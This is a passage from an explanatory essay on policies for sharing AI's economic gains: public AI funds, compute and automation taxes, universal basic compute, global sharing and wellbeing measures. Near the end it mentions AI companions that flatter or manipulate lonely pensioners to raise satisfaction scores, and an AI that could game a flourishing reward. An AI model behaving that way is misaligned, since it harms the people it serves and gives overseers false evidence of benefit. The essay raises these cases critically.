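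A fund could reduce the conflict by giving up its votes, but the public would then have no say in what the companies did. Under Sanders's bill, seven commissioners would instead vote the public's shares and appoint directors to company boards. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that this would create a new system of regulation. (The payment would be yearly, not monthly as the headline says.) The bill would cover companies such as Tesla and Dell and make firms separate their AI business from their other business. Reason also expects it to lower the valuations behind the $7 trillion estimate. If they fell by 30 per cent, the yearly payment would drop to about $720.

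Canada is already buying a stake in an AI developer. BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech* reports that the government will invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that will have to report on the jobs it creates in Canada. The investment is at most about C$40 per Canadian, so even an excellent return would barely affect anyone's income. The government mainly wants jobs and some influence over the technology. Unlike Sanders's fund, Canada is paying for its shares, so taxpayers could lose their money.

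Canada will also have a C$25 billion wealth fund that can buy shares in Canadian AI companies. Bloomberg's *Canada’s Sovereign Wealth Fund to Start Its Retail Offering in 2027* reports that the public can invest through notes that guarantee the money they put in and pay more if the fund does well. Those notes will help people who have savings. OpenAI's proposal is more generous in this respect, because it would include citizens who have nothing to invest.

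### Taxes on capital, compute and automated work

Governments would need new taxes even if they never paid a basic income, because much of their revenue comes from wages. The Decoder lists three taxes in OpenAI's April paper: higher taxes on the capital gains of the rich, corporate taxes on lasting profits from AI, and taxes "related to automated labor".

In the earlier example, an insurer replaces clerks earning $10 million with an AI service costing $6 million. American payroll taxes, which help fund pensions and health care, take about 15.3 per cent of most wages, split equally between employer and worker. The government therefore loses about $1.5 million a year in payroll tax, in addition to the clerks' income tax. A tax of about 25 per cent on the AI service would replace the lost payroll tax. The insurer would then pay $7.5 million for the service, compared with nearly $10.8 million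 for the clerks and its half of their payroll tax, so it would still replace them.

Automated labour would be hard to tax because it is hard to define. A spreadsheet does work that clerks once did by hand, and an AI system that helps one accountant do the work of three hasn't clearly replaced anyone. Compute is easier to measure, because much of it is in large data centres. But a flat tax on compute would charge a cancer researcher the same rate as an insurer. A tax on unusually high profits would do less harm to useful projects, since a project that only just covers its costs would pay nothing.

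Restrepo's formula shows what a compute tax might do to wages. The accountant in the earlier example earns $30 an hour because replacing her takes 20 units of compute, each worth $1.50 elsewhere. If the supply of compute is fixed, a tax on all of it reduces its owners' income and leaves her wage at $30. If the government instead taxes only the compute used for accountancy, at 20 per cent, replacing her costs $36 an hour, so her wage can rise to $36. Her clients pay for that increase, and the economy loses a little output because compute no longer goes where it is most useful.

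Opponents of all these taxes warn that investors would build less. Existing data centres would remain, but their owners may not order new ones if a tax takes much of the return. The size of this effect depends heavily on the tax's design. Under the Sanders bill, a company with receipts of $199 million keeps all its shares, and one with $200 million gives up half, so a growing company has a strong reason to keep its receipts just below $200 million. The Windfall Clause avoids this problem because a company always keeps at least half of any additional profit. Some supporters also don't mind slower development, and Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

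A company could also move abroad. In his 2021 essay, Altman suggested taxing companies on the share of their revenue that came from Americans, wherever they had their headquarters. That would work well for the United States, because few companies would give up their American customers. A small country would have less leverage, because companies could more easily stop selling there. Taxing data centres would be riskier for any country acting alone, since a company can train its next model wherever electricity is cheapest and taxes are lowest.

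None of these taxes requires people to have jobs. But the people who benefit can enforce them only through elections, unless a law also entitles each person to a payment.

### Shares of compute

In a 2024 podcast interview, Altman also wondered whether the future might involve "universal basic compute", in which everyone gets a share of a powerful model's computing capacity to use, sell or donate to something like cancer research.

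If people can sell their slices, this is effectively income that rises and falls with the value of AI. In the invented economy with 800,000 units of compute and 100 workers, wages stay at $30 an hour however much compute there is, so anyone who depended on wages alone would miss nearly all of the growth from added compute. If the workers jointly owned a tenth of the compute, each would have 800 units and receive $1,200 an hour from them.

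A share of AI that people can't sell is worth less to them, particularly if they're poor, because they can't use it to pay rent. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's April paper compares access to AI with access to electricity or literacy and calls for free or cheap options. That would help people learn and start businesses, but a free account wouldn't give them property they could sell.

How long a gain lasts also depends on exactly what people own. AI chips lose about 30 per cent of their value a year, so a share in a particular set of chips would be worth less than 3 per cent of its original value after ten years. A lasting share would have to be a claim on part of whatever capacity the company had at the time. The company would then have less compute to sell, and a customer could enforce the claim only if she had a contract the company couldn't rewrite.

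### Keeping workers valuable

Some economists would rather keep people's work valuable than compensate them for losing it. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, for example, want to steer technology towards tools that help workers, partly by ending tax rules that favour equipment over staff. The Decoder reports several similar ideas in OpenAI's April paper. Companies that keep and train workers would get incentives linked to wages, and employees would help decide where to use AI. Employers and unions would also test a 32-hour week at full pay, which would raise hourly pay by 25 per cent for someone who now works 40 hours.

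Steering AI towards helping workers rather than replacing them has an advantage over a fund or a tax, because workers whom employers need can bargain for themselves. But steering is difficult when the same system can do both. Once AGI could do an accountant's whole job more cheaply, a subsidy would have to grow every year to keep her employed. Steering could still be very valuable before then, since people would keep some bargaining power while they tried to win something more permanent.

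### People in other countries

Altman's fund would pay American citizens, and Sanders's would pay people in the United States. In its April paper, quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI wrote that solutions "must ultimately be global", though the paper's wealth fund is also for citizens.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018) that people outside the country that builds a superintelligence are owed a share of the gains because they bear some of the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI could die if a superintelligence goes wrong, so fairness requires that she also gain if it goes well. They also argue that it is in most people's interest to agree to share the gains before anyone knows which company or country will succeed, much as homeowners buy fire insurance before they know whose house will burn.

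In a much richer world, sharing with foreigners would be cheap too. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5 per cent of world output could pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. That would take about six doublings. World income per person has recently doubled about every 35 years, a rate at which six doublings would take roughly two centuries, but they expect superintelligence to make growth much faster. A very rich country might then be able to give the whole world a good life with 0.1 per cent of its income. They think the important thing would be to make sure it gave something.

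Present sums are much smaller. The 5 per cent stake that would pay each American $6 a year would pay about 25 cents each if shared among everyone in the world. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, $488 billion would give roughly 10 billion people about $49 each in 2060, or the poorest billion $488 each, which would be a great deal of money for a family living on a few dollars a day.

Enforcement is the hardest part, since foreigners have no vote. The Windfall Clause could give an international body the right to sue on their behalf. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea is a partial precedent. Before commercial mining had begun, it declared the minerals of the deep seabed to be the "common heritage of mankind" and set up an authority to share the proceeds. The United States never ratified it, and a treaty on AI profits would be much less useful if the countries with the most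 profitable companies stayed out.

### Whether people could rely on the payments

If people lived on a public payment, the government could threaten to cut it. Alaska's oil fund, which Eastern Eye compares with Altman's plan, shows that the security of such a payment depends on the legal details. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but not the yearly dividend that every eligible resident receives. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld his power to do so.

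A constitution could protect the payment as well as the principal. A government could also give each person shares in their own name, as Altman's essay partly proposed, so that taking them back would mean seizing private property. But some people would sell their shares to pay a debt and have nothing to live on later, unless the law stopped them from selling. Neither arrangement would restrain a government that could ignore the courts, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments could do so once officials and soldiers are no longer human. So securing any benefit also requires people to keep some control over the institutions that enforce it.

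### Making flourishing the target

People might receive money reliably and still not live well. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes putting Ruan's theory of value into practice by measuring people's lives directly and judging AI by the results. Its measures cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and combine surveys with other records. Its *Return on Flourishing* compares the improvement a project causes with the project's costs and risks.

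Suppose a town spends $100,000 on AI companions for 500 lonely pensioners. Their social well-being rises by 1 point on a ten-point scale, while that of similar pensioners without companions rises by 0.6. The companions therefore add 0.4 points per person, or 200 points in total, at $500 per point. A lunch club for 200 pensioners costs the same and adds 0.9 points per person compared with doing nothing, or 180 points in total, at about $556 per point. By this measure, the AI companions are slightly better value.

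If the town paid the supplier by the point, the supplier could design companions that coax pensioners into giving cheerful answers, or that leave them content never to see anyone. This is an example of Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to stop being reliable once people have a reason to push it up. When English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the clock wouldn't start.

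Existing evidence suggests how a measure of loneliness could mislead. Ruan and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and others that assigned people to more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with meeting people in person and were more likely to want to use the chatbot again. They might not report feeling lonely, even while getting out of the habit of friendship.

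Ruan and colleagues would use minimum standards to apply her rule that gains elsewhere can't make up for severe losses. If the pensioners saw their friends much less, the project would fail no matter how happy they said they were. These standards would prevent some of the worst results, though a supplier could still arrange a two-minute phone call that counted as seeing a friend. Independent checks would help, as would measures the supplier didn't know about in advance.

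Ruan and colleagues are less consistent about how far AI itself should pursue flourishing. They want it to become a "governing objective function" for AI systems, but also say their measure isn't ready to serve as an AI's reward. That caution is sensible, because a town council might find a few ways to improve its score without helping anyone, and a far cleverer system could find many more. They also haven't tested the framework in a field trial or settled how much weight each part of life should get, and they think the public should help decide the weights. For now, it would be safer to use such measures to check whether an AI project has helped people than to tell an AI to maximise the scores.

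A measure alone doesn't entitle anyone to support, but a law could make it do so. OpenAI's April paper proposes cash assistance, training vouchers and more flexible unemployment benefits that would start automatically when measures of job-market disruption passed set thresholds. If the law were clear enough, a dismissed clerk could sue for the benefits without having to persuade a minister that they were needed. An independent office would need to produce the figures, because the government would save money if they stayed below the thresholds.
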